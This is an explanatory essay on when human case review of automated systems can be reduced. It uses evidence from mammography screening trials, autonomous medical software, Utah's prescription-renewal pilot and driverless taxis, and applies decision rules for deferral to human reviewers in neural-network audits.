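European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either standard double reading or reading supported by an AI system called Transpara.

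Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reported where the cancers were found among the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

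| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The radiologists saw the score before they read the mammogram. This risked automation bias, but Lång and colleagues chose it because they expected the scores to help radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists turned the marks on only after looking at the mammogram without them.

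The researchers worried that a single reader would miss more cancers, so they planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could stop the trial if the detection rate was as low as three cancers per 1,000 women, but the rate in the AI group was 6.1. They also allowed only radiologists with more than two years of experience to read alone.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and that are found between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

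| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings, and screening found 29% more cancers with almost no extra false alarms. The interval cancers matter most for safety because they include cancers that a second radiologist might have caught. Gommers and colleagues set out to rule out a rise of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which narrowly rules out such a rise, though the apparent fall could easily be due to chance.

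The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Sensitivity counts interval cancers as missed, and the rates above imply about 82 of these with AI and 93 without. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Since the two groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers, most of the extra ones would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Some are presumably dangerous cancers caught early, and some might never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, with no increase in the lowest-grade growths confined to the milk ducts. This makes it more likely that the extra cancers were dangerous ones caught early, but only longer follow-up can confirm it.

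MASAI removed most second readings, but the radiologists kept the decision to recall a woman, and they used it. The software marked the riskiest 1% or so of examinations as extra high risk, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Among the first 39,996 women, they recalled 189 of the 490 in this group, and 136 turned out to have cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added 301 women to the 861 whom the radiologists recalled, an increase of 35%. (A few of those 301 may have had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed.)

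All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. A study of the Danish screening programme also suggests that AI could safely cut radiologists' workload by about a third, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

Norway is running a larger test. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes two randomised trials, one planned for about 140,000 women and one for about 40,000. Radiologists in the larger trial don't see the software's results until they meet to discuss a suspicious finding, while those in the smaller trial see them from the start, as in MASAI. Comparing the two trials won't isolate the effect of hiding the results, because the smaller trial also assigns medium-risk mammograms to a single reader. In both trials, a radiologist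 still reads every mammogram that the software rates low-risk.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

The MASAI figures are an argument for reducing human review further. Three-quarters of the examinations scored 1 to 7, and radiologists found about one cancer per 5,000 of these. If no one had read them, readings in the first part of the trial would have fallen by about 81% instead of 44%. Radiologists would have detected six fewer cancers in the AI group, for a total of 238, compared with 203 in the other group.

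Six may be too low, though, because the radiologists knew that these mammograms had low scores, and the researchers meant that knowledge to make them slower to raise an alarm. Some women also came with a lump or another symptom, information that software given only the images wouldn't have. These symptoms led to 114 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9.

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. The researchers compared standard double reading with a strategy in which mammograms that the AI software Transpara rated low-risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

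For every 1,000 women, the new strategy therefore found one more cancer and recalled about seven more women. Both increases came from the third of mammograms that radiologists still read, now with AI support, because women whose mammograms the software cleared were counted as normal and not recalled. The rise in detection therefore doesn't show much about whether the software was right to clear the others. Checking that would require counting the cancers that later appear in the women it cleared. Both rates rose only for ordinary digital mammograms and stayed stable for tomosynthesis, which builds up a three-dimensional picture of the breast.

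A Stockholm study of 55,581 women provides another estimate of what software can do alone. Of the 269 cancers found by any reader, one radiologist plus AI found 261 and two radiologists found 250, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, who ran the study, put the figure for AI alone at 246. But two radiologists discussed the suspicious cases before anyone recalled a woman, so even with "AI alone," people judged the positive results.

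Software that works well in one programme may not work well in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of AI reading mammograms on its own and found an average AUC of about 0.89. A new programme could expect an AUC anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, and neither the year nor the design of the studies explained the spread. The paper concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. The Spanish strategy stops short of full replacement, but it still depends on the risk scores meaning the same thing in each clinic.

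A threshold set on old mammograms may not work on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 stored mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to reset the threshold. When radiologists read every mammogram, they may catch cancers that a badly set threshold misses. If low-risk mammograms go unread, those cancers would go unnoticed until the women fell ill.

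Lång and colleagues preferred to leave the recall decision with radiologists, partly because the legal position of AI as a sole reader is uncertain. They also warned that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on the software over time. That risk is greatest where a radiologist reads thousands of low-risk mammograms for each cancer, so the remaining reader in MASAI may come to contribute less than the trial measured.

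### Eye tests, chest radiographs and insulin

Other medical systems already act without a human reviewing each case. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness if untreated. Staff in a family doctor's office photograph a patient's eyes, and the software immediately either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year, without a specialist looking at the photographs first.

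The evidence came from Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American sites. The targets, set before the trial, were to exceed 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and the system reached 87.2% and 90.7%. An outside reading centre determined the correct diagnoses from wider photographs and retinal scans that the software did not use, so the trial measured more than agreement with another reader of the same pictures. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.

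A sensitivity of 87.2% means the system misses about one case in eight. This may be acceptable because the disease usually develops slowly, the patient should be back in a year, and the alternative is often no test at all. In a trial published in 2024, Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI eye test during their clinic visit or to a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group had an eye exam within six months, compared with only 22% of the second. If most patients don't see the specialist, the AI test would find more cases even if the specialist is more accurate.

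Other systems for the same task did much worse on ordinary clinic photographs. When Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven of them on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans, the systems' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. One product's successful trial doesn't show that similar products are safe to use without human review.

Chest radiographs show how little human review can be given up when the software has to be extremely cautious. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, which reports normal chest radiographs without a radiologist and leaves all the others for a person. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested it on stored images from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It correctly marked 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal radiographs as needing a radiologist, and missed only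 one of the 617 with critical findings. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, so it would have handled 7.8% of all the radiographs without a radiologist.

That share depends on the patients. Nearly three-quarters of these radiographs were abnormal, and the software could clear a much larger share at a clinic that mostly screens healthy people. The radiologists' original reports mentioned an abnormality in only 72% of the abnormal cases, although the radiologists may have left out some findings that were minor or already known.

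Insulin dosing involves a different kind of autonomy, because the software changes the treatment as well as judging a result. Many people with type 2 diabetes need a daily dose of long-acting insulin, and finding the right dose takes repeated small changes. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested a voice assistant that asks patients for their morning blood sugar and tells them how much insulin to take, using rules set beforehand by a clinician. For eight weeks, 32 patients used either the assistant or standard care. Half of those with the assistant reached a stable dose within about 15 days, while fewer than half of the others had reached one after 56 days. By the end, 13 of 16 patients with the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of 16 with standard care. UpDoc has since developed the idea into a product.

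The trial was too small to detect rare harms, such as a dangerous drop in blood sugar. However, dosing mistakes show up quickly. If the dose is too high, the next morning's reading is low, and the software can reduce the dose or tell the patient to call the clinic. The clinician reviews the rules once rather than approving each dose. Automated insulin pumps adjust the supply every few minutes, too often for a doctor to approve each change.

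### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying to remove human review of individual cases in stages. In a pilot that began around the start of 2026, a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The patient answers questions about their health, the software checks their prescription history, and if it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. It can't start new treatments, change existing ones or renew controlled substances. At the launch, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* listed 190 permitted drugs and reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the software would handle the class alone and pass only uncertain cases to a person.

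Five months of results from Utah's AI prescribing pilot suggest that the software isn't yet ready to renew prescriptions without physician review. It proposed a renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals unnecessary.

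For every 100 requests, the numbers work out roughly as follows:

| What the software did | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a renewal | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| Passed the case on | 19 | 9 (thought this overcautious) |

If the software had acted alone, about six patients in 100 would have received a renewal that a physician wanted to check further. Most of those renewals may have been harmless. But the physicians relied on information the software had gathered and saw its recommendation as they judged each case, so automation bias could have made them agree with it more often. The company had earlier told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but that was a different task and the company did the review itself.

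The original plan's review of 250 renewals would also show mainly how the software handles common situations, and could miss a dangerous drug interaction that might affect one patient in several thousand. As Becker's Hospital Review describes it, the plan doesn't specify how many disagreements would keep a class of medicine under review, and completing a set number of reviews is a poor reason to stop unless the results are good.

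Physicians were still checking every refill in Utah's AI prescription pilot when KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported on it, although the company expected to move to full automation soon. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked Utah to halt the programme. The five people who oversee it are AI specialists, and none is a doctor. They could judge the software's error rate, but they would need a doctor's help to decide which errors matter.

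Errors in renewals can also be hard to see. A patient who reacts badly to a drug may stop taking it without telling anyone, or a new doctor may treat the side effect as a separate illness. Without planned follow-up, the state would know how many renewals the software issued but not how many it should have refused.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxi operators have given up more human review than almost anyone in medicine. Remote staff could not approve every steering movement, so the car drives itself and staff help when it sends a request. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, says its staff answer questions about unusual scenes, such as which lanes are open around an accident, and that the car makes the final driving decision.

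The companies had evidence for this because cars cover a great many miles and crashes are usually obvious. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes that caused injuries.

But a car contacts a remote worker only when its software detects a problem. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car from Cruise, another operator. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb and dragged her about six metres. No remote worker had the chance to prevent this, because the software didn't flag the situation for human help. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, since the same error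 could have occurred in any of them.

Automated systems can also send too many requests for help at once. When a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars could handle dark junctions but sometimes sent staff a request to confirm what to do. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and stopped cars blocked the streets. A hospital that uses software to pass difficult cases to a radiologist could have the same problem if a new scanner made every image look unusual.

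### What made it possible to drop case review

The systems differ in how much they do alone, how people discover their errors and when a person steps in.

| System | What it does without case review | How errors come to light | When a person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish mammography strategy | Clears low-risk mammograms | Later cancers | For all other mammograms |
| Diabetic eye test | Clears or refers patients | Later eye examinations | After a referral, or if photographs are poor |
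| Chest radiographs | Reports normal images | Later scans or a second reading | For every image it can't clear |
| Insulin assistant | Changes doses within set rules | The next blood sugar readings | When readings fall outside the rules |
| Utah renewals, as planned | Renews listed prescriptions | Side effects, if someone reports them | When the software is uncertain |
| Driverless taxis | Drive | Crashes and blocked roads | When the car asks |

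Each medical system has a narrow task. The eye test looks for one disease, and the Utah chatbot can only renew drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. Because the tasks are narrow, people can decide in advance what counts as an error. Driving is a much broader task, which is probably one reason self-driving cars have failed in stranger ways.

Most of the systems also produce enough outcomes that people can check later to be informative. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women because interval cancers affect fewer than two women in 1,000, and even then it only just ruled out a 20% increase in them. The Utah pilot does less well here because the people running it may never hear about side effects. The insulin trial had very few patients, but a wrong dose affects the next glucose readings, so the software and the clinic get frequent feedback.

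In all of these fields, software can refer cases to a person, but people review only the cases it refers. Medicine has dealt with this mainly by letting software clear the results it is most confident about and send the positive ones to a doctor. Doctors therefore review the false alarms, but nobody reviews the missed cases until the disease appears.

### Does a model audit meet these conditions?

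A model audit meets the last condition easily. A dermatologist can take a week to review a flagged neuron, far longer than a taxi in the middle of a junction can wait for an answer. Sending every difficult flag to a person also takes little work, because a tool may report only a dozen.

However, the small number of flags makes performance hard to measure. If a developer let software judge a dozen flags and a dermatologist later agreed with every judgment, the software could still be wrong quite often. The developer could combine results from many audits, but a tool that judges plasters well in one network may do badly on chest tubes in another.

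How narrow the task is depends on the decision. Recognising that a group of neurons responds to rulers is about as narrow as identifying a chest radiograph as normal. But whether red skin around a mole is a valid sign of melanoma is an open medical question, and there may be no agreed answer to score the software against.

Model audits also have no equivalent of an interval cancer, one diagnosed between screenings that can reveal an earlier miss. If a reviewer wrongly accepts the plaster neurons as harmless, doctors will see a series of missed melanomas, and someone would have to notice that each had a plaster beside it. A developer can discover the mistake sooner by adding plasters to images, but this checks only the part of the reviewer's verdict that has a testable answer.

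A mistake in an audit also affects every clinic that uses the classifier, much as one fault in Cruise's software affected all its cars. The radiologists in MASAI, by contrast, could make different mistakes.

For the same reason, dropping case review makes the model audit more important. MASAI found more cancers overall with AI, but fewer invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram (31 in the AI group and 40 in the other group). The difference in lobular cancers could well be due to chance. But if the software really did give them low scores, leaving low-risk mammograms unread would mean missing the ones that radiologists still caught. No single reader would spot the pattern, so someone has to look for it in the model or in the combined results.

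Model audits have, in one respect, already given up more human review than breast screening has. When a tool flags 1% of the neurons in a layer, people usually examine only those, just as the Spanish strategy left low-risk mammograms unread. But screening programmes can count the cancers that later appear among the women they cleared, while auditors get no comparable count of what the tool missed unless someone checks the unflagged neurons.

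## How can one work out how much review is still needed?

The amount of review a model audit needs depends mostly on how many harmful representations the tool misses, how many the reviewers wrongly dismiss, and how much harm a missed fault does compared with the effort of a review. With these numbers, a simple rule can determine which flags a person should see and which software can settle alone. Researchers have tried versions of this rule on stored medical scans, often greatly reducing the work left for reviewers. The rule is harder to apply to model audits, because nobody has measured the numbers and a single audit produces too few flags to estimate them well.

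### An invented audit

Suppose a layer has 1,010 representations, of which 10 are harmful. The tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. (All of these figures are invented.) It sorts the layer as follows:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 950 | 951 |

A reviewer who looks only at the flags inspects 59 representations instead of 1,010, a saving of 94%. About 15% of the flags are correct. (DORA, set to flag 1% of neurons, would give about ten flags here.)

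Nobody knows how often experts judge such flags correctly, so suppose the reviewer recognises 80% of the harmful representations that the tool flags. They would then catch about seven of the ten. The tool would have missed one of the other three, and the reviewer would have dismissed about two.

The same reviewer would catch eight of the ten by inspecting the whole layer, assuming that they stayed equally alert through 1,000 harmless neurons. The tool therefore saves 94% of the work and reduces the average catch by less than one harmful representation. That seems worthwhile, and some of the time saved could go to a second review. A perfect tool would raise the average catch from 7.2 to 8, while a second reviewer who rechecked the dismissed flags, with the same skill and unrelated mistakes, would raise it to 8.6. The second figure is optimistic because real reviewers who see the same evidence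 will share some mistakes.

### Looking for what the tool missed

One harmful representation remains among the 951 unflagged ones. To have a 95% chance of including it in a random sample, the reviewer would have to inspect 904 of them. Together with the 59 flags, that makes 963 inspections, only 47 fewer than inspecting all 1,010 representations without the tool.

Even this assumes the reviewer will recognise the harmful representation when they see it. A reviewer who recognises 80% of harmful representations has at most an 80% chance of finding it, even after inspecting all 951.

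Random sampling is better at showing that the tool hasn't missed many harmful items. The table assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes and finds nothing harmful in the sample.

| Unflagged representations inspected | What the result rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27 or more harmful ones among the 951 |
| 300 | 8 or more |
| 738 | 2 or more |
| 904 | Any |

Sampling 100 neurons is probably worthwhile, because outlier tools are least reliable when a shortcut is so common that it looks normal. If 50 neurons responded to rulers and the tool flagged none of them, the sample would almost certainly include a few. But reviewers should not treat a clean sample as evidence that the layer contains no harmful representations.

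The neighbours of a correct flag are a good place to look for the last few faults, since Bykov and colleagues found six more neurons that respond to Chinese characters close to the one that DORA had flagged.

A second tool that works differently can also help estimate roughly how many harmful representations both tools missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from two rounds of trapping. If one tool finds nine harmful representations and the other finds eight, with seven in common, the estimated total is 9 × 8 / 7, or about 10.3. The tools have found ten between them, so few probably remain. But if both tools miss the same kind of fault, the estimate will be too low.

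### When a review is worth its cost

The example so far sends every flag to the reviewer. Whether each flag deserves a review is an old question in statistics. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system with a reject option, meaning that it can decline to answer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, in which the system should hand over a case when the expected loss from its own answer is at least as large as the loss from handing it over.

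If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a handover carries a penalty of $c$, a system choosing between two answers hands over whenever the probability of the first answer is between $c$ and $1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a handover penalty of 0.2, in which the system answers "yes" only if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8. A handover with a penalty above 0.5 is never worthwhile, because choosing the more likely answer has an expected penalty of at most 0.5.

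In an audit, the two possible errors have very different costs. Suppose that leaving a harmful representation in the model costs 100, wrongly removing a valid concept costs 10, and a review costs 1. If a flag has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the software has two automatic choices:

- Dismissing the flag costs $100p$ on average.
- Removing the representation costs $10(1-p)$ on average.

If the reviewer makes no errors, a review has an expected loss of exactly 1. Review is worthwhile when dismissing the flag and removing the representation would each have a higher expected loss, which happens when $p$ is between 0.01 and 0.9. Below 0.01, the software should dismiss the flag, and above 0.9 it should remove the representation. If the loss from a missed harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the lower limit falls to 0.001 and the upper limit does not change.

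With a perfect reviewer, then, almost every flag deserves a review, including all those in the worked example if each has the average probability of 15%. Real reviewers make mistakes, and these belong in the calculation too. If $M$ is the cost of a missed harm, $W$ the cost of a wrong removal, $R$ the cost of a review, $H$ the reviewer's hit rate and $F$ their false-alarm rate, a review is worthwhile when

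$$\min\{pM,\ (1-p)W\} > R + p(1-H)M + (1-p)FW$$

The left side is the cost of the cheaper automatic choice. The right side is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors.

Suppose the reviewer recognises 80% of harmful representations and wrongly upholds 10% of false flags. At a miss cost of 100, the range where review is worthwhile shrinks from 0.01–0.9 to about 0.025–0.28. At a miss cost of 1,000, it shrinks to about 0.0025–0.04. The table gives the total cost of each way of handling the 59 flags.

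| Treatment of the 59 flags | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss them all | 900 | 9,000 |
| Remove them all | 500 | 500 |
| Send them all to the imperfect reviewer | 289 | 1,909 |
| Send them all to a perfect reviewer | 59 | 59 |

When a miss is very harmful, asking this reviewer is worse than removing everything the tool flagged, because the two harmful representations the reviewer dismisses do more damage than removing the 50 valid concepts would. This doesn't mean that a developer should remove all 59, because the calculation treats the damage from 50 wrong removals as 50 times the damage from one, and a network that loses that many valid concepts may stop working. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer keeps the same threshold when a miss becomes ten times more harmful. A reviewer who knew how much damage each kind of error does would dismiss a flag only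 on strong evidence, which would reduce the total damage.

The rule also suggests which flags to review first when reviewers can't get through them all. If the software may remove representations by itself and the miss cost is 100, review is most useful for flags with a probability of harm of about 9%, where removing the representation and leaving it in have the same expected cost. A perfect review of such a flag saves about 8, while reviewing a flag with a probability of 80% saves only 1. Tools usually list the most suspicious flags first. That ranking is appropriate when only a person may order a removal, because any representation that isn't reviewed then stays in the model.

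### Learning who should decide

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every handover, although a person may be much better at some cases than at others. Methods for learning to defer use records of an expert's past decisions to predict, for each new case, whether the expert or the software is more likely to be right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) traces this work back to the reject option. One simple version it describes trains the software without regard to the expert, estimates how uncertain each is, and gives the case to whichever is less uncertain.

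There may also be several experts to choose from. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) handles this with a second model, called a rejector, which returns 0 if the software should decide and otherwise the number of the expert who should. An audit could use this to send a flag about rulers to a developer and a flag about skin colour to a dermatologist, whose time is scarcer.

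The best-known medical version is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022; journal version 2023), designed it for diagnostic AI that a hospital can't modify. The diagnostic AI gives each scan a confidence score. A small second program uses only that score to either accept the AI's answer or send the scan to the usual clinicians, who read it without AI.

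Dvijotham and colleagues needed three facts about each past case to train this program: the AI's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test. The program estimates how likely the AI and the clinicians are to be right at each score, and it defers to the clinicians wherever they are more likely to be right. With few cases, many cut-offs fit the past data equally well, so the program smooths its estimates before choosing the cut-offs. Smoothing made little difference with large sets of past cases, but it helped on an American collection that had only 26 cancers to learn from.

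Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. The table shows the settings chosen to reduce false alarms.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
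| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

When CoDoC deferred to double reading, it cut radiologists' work by two-thirds and recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, without finding fewer cancers. The version with one reader needs more caution because its sensitivity was about three percentage points lower than double reading's, or about 13 fewer cancers found in this group. Dvijotham and colleagues call this version superior to double reading, but they counted a loss of up to five points as no worse.

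CoDoC doesn't always help. In a second test, Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms for three of them, but not for the two best, which were already much more accurate than the radiologists. To find out whether a better deferral program could have helped, they trained the program on the test cases themselves, which would normally make a test invalid. Even then it gained almost nothing, so no rule based on these confidence scores could have made the radiologists useful to those two systems.

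An audit team could use this test to calculate the largest gain any such rule could achieve before deciding whether to set one up. The team would need the software's scores, the reviewers' verdicts and the right answers for a set of planted artefacts. A gain of zero would show that the software's confidence does not help identify when reviewers are needed, though reviewers could still be useful.

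The CoDoC results come from simulations on old records. The clinicians had read those scans as part of their ordinary work, and they might do better or worse if they knew they had been given a scan because it was difficult for software. Most of the researchers worked for Google, which funded the study.

### Other medical tests of deferral

The savings in clinicians' work vary widely between studies. Google's *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* reports 93% less work for clinicians on lung-cancer scans, with 11% fewer false positives and no loss of sensitivity. *AI clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) used data from a chest X-ray aid already in clinical use and estimated a saving of 4.8%. Clinicians disagreed with the software in only 6.5% of cases, but the program meant to predict those disagreements raised too many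 false alarms. A developer therefore can't apply the saving from one study to another task, still less to a model audit.

Deferral can also mean waiting for more evidence. *DoC* (2026) describes a system that follows a conversation with an emergency patient and at each point either commits to a diagnosis or waits. In a test on 60 dialogues, it was right more often than a clinician after 30% of the conversation (70.0% against 61.7%), but less often at the end (80.0% against 90.0%). The clinician also rated the system's behaviour over each whole dialogue, judging it helpful in 58.3% of them and harmful in 33.3%. These are one person's ratings, but they suggest that a system can be fairly accurate by the end of a conversation and still do harm by committing to a diagnosis at the wrong moment.

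An audit tool has a similar third choice, which is to paste the suspect feature into some test images. If this test costs much less than a review, the tool should usually run it before dismissing a flag or sending the flag to a dermatologist.

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a language-model system that passes uncertain diagnoses to a person with a written summary of the reasons for and against. Such a summary would save an audit reviewer time, but they would see the software's reasoning before forming their own view.

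### What the rule needs

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 15 of every 100 flags given a 15% probability of being harmful really are harmful. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains that Chow's rule assumes the exact probabilities are known and isn't appropriate when a program has to estimate them from data. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice. Both papers describe choosing the thresholds from error rates measured on labelled cases instead. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class, which reduced the harm from wrong probabilities in a test on remote-sensing images. In an audit, this might mean one threshold for flags about rulers and a stricter one for flags about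 skin colour.

The probabilities needn't be precise for every flag, because the rule depends only on which side of a limit each one falls. With a miss cost of 100 and a perfect reviewer, a flag goes to the reviewer whether its probability is 20% or 60%. Imprecision becomes a problem near the lower limit, below which the software would dismiss flags by itself.

If a developer wants the software to dismiss one kind of flag without review, they first have to show that fewer than 1 in 100 flags of that kind are harmful. To show this with 95% confidence, reviewers must find 299 of them in a row harmless. If missing a harmful flag is 1,000 times as bad as doing one extra review, the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the number needed rises to 2,995. The audit in the example produced 59 flags of all kinds, so a developer might need dozens of audits to collect enough flags of one kind.

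The reviewers' own mistakes make this harder. If they miss a fifth of the harmful representations, their records will make the flags look safer than they are. Letting the software remove representations is easier to justify than letting it dismiss flags, because 29 correct flags in a row are enough to show that more than 90% of the representations of a certain kind are harmful. The evidence will therefore usually support automatic removal of obvious artefacts long before it supports automatic dismissal of any flags.

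The rule also fails on new kinds of fault. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for handing a case over: ambiguity rejection, when the case resembles earlier ones whose answers differed, and novelty rejection, when it is unlike anything in the training data. A probability based on earlier cases means little for a novel one. For example, software trained on flags about plasters and rulers might rate neurons that respond to a new camera's colour processing as unlikely to cause harm, just because they don't resemble the ones flagged before.

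The usual remedy is a separate filter that measures how closely a new case resembles the old ones. Hendrickx and colleagues describe combining the two checks so that a case goes to a person if either rejects it. An audit team could likewise send the reviewer every flag unlike those in earlier audits, whatever its estimated probability. But the filter only checks flags the tool has raised, so it can't catch a new kind of fault that the tool never flagged.

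### Filtering flags without losing the harmful ones

In many audits, people will not agree on how to weigh a missed melanoma against a lost concept. A team can avoid the question by setting the share of harmful items it is willing to miss, then removing as many harmless ones as possible. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to mathematical proofs. AI systems now produce more candidate proofs than experts can check, and most of them are wrong. The aim is to discard wrong proofs while losing at most, say, 5% of the correct ones.

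Correct proofs are the rare items that must reach the expert, so they correspond to the harmful representations in an audit. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the expert's workload. In the terms of an audit, where $p$ is the share of representations that are harmful, it becomes

$$\text{reviews per harmful item kept} = 1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}{p \times \text{sensitivity}}$$

For the worked example, this gives 6.6 reviews for each harmful representation, the same as 59 flags divided by nine. Raising the tool's specificity from 95% to 98% would cut the figure to 3.2.

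Nie and colleagues propose OSVerify, which separates finding possible errors in a proof from checking them, on the assumption that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. One language model splits the proof into parts and lists possible errors in each. Another considers each suspected error separately and judges 16 times whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The software discards the proof only if enough of these judgments agree that the error is serious.

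When Nie and colleagues allowed a loss of 5% of the correct proofs, OSVerify left experts with an average of 46% fewer wrong proofs to review than a method in which a model votes on each whole proof. Training the second model increased the reduction to 57%. The researchers mostly used older, weaker models to imitate problems that are too hard for the software.

A stricter limit on losses can remove the benefit entirely. On one set of university competition problems, OSVerify with an untrained model discarded 70% of the wrong proofs when Nie and colleagues permitted a loss of 5%, but none when they permitted no loss. With the trained model, it discarded 86% even when no loss was permitted. An audit team that insisted on losing no harmful representations might likewise find that a filter saved its reviewers no work.

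The team also needs known examples to set the filter's threshold. Nie and colleagues mostly chose theirs using the test proofs, which makes the results look better than they should, but they also ran a fairer check using 100 other correct proofs. Aiming to discard at most 5% of correct proofs, they discarded two of 50 correct test proofs and 45 of 58 wrong ones. Their procedure allows a 10% chance that the true rate of discarding correct proofs exceeds the target. By the same formula, an audit team would need at least 45 known harmful representations to set any useful threshold with a 5% target, and the invented layer has only ten. Planted artefacts could make up the shortfall if they resemble natural faults closely enough.

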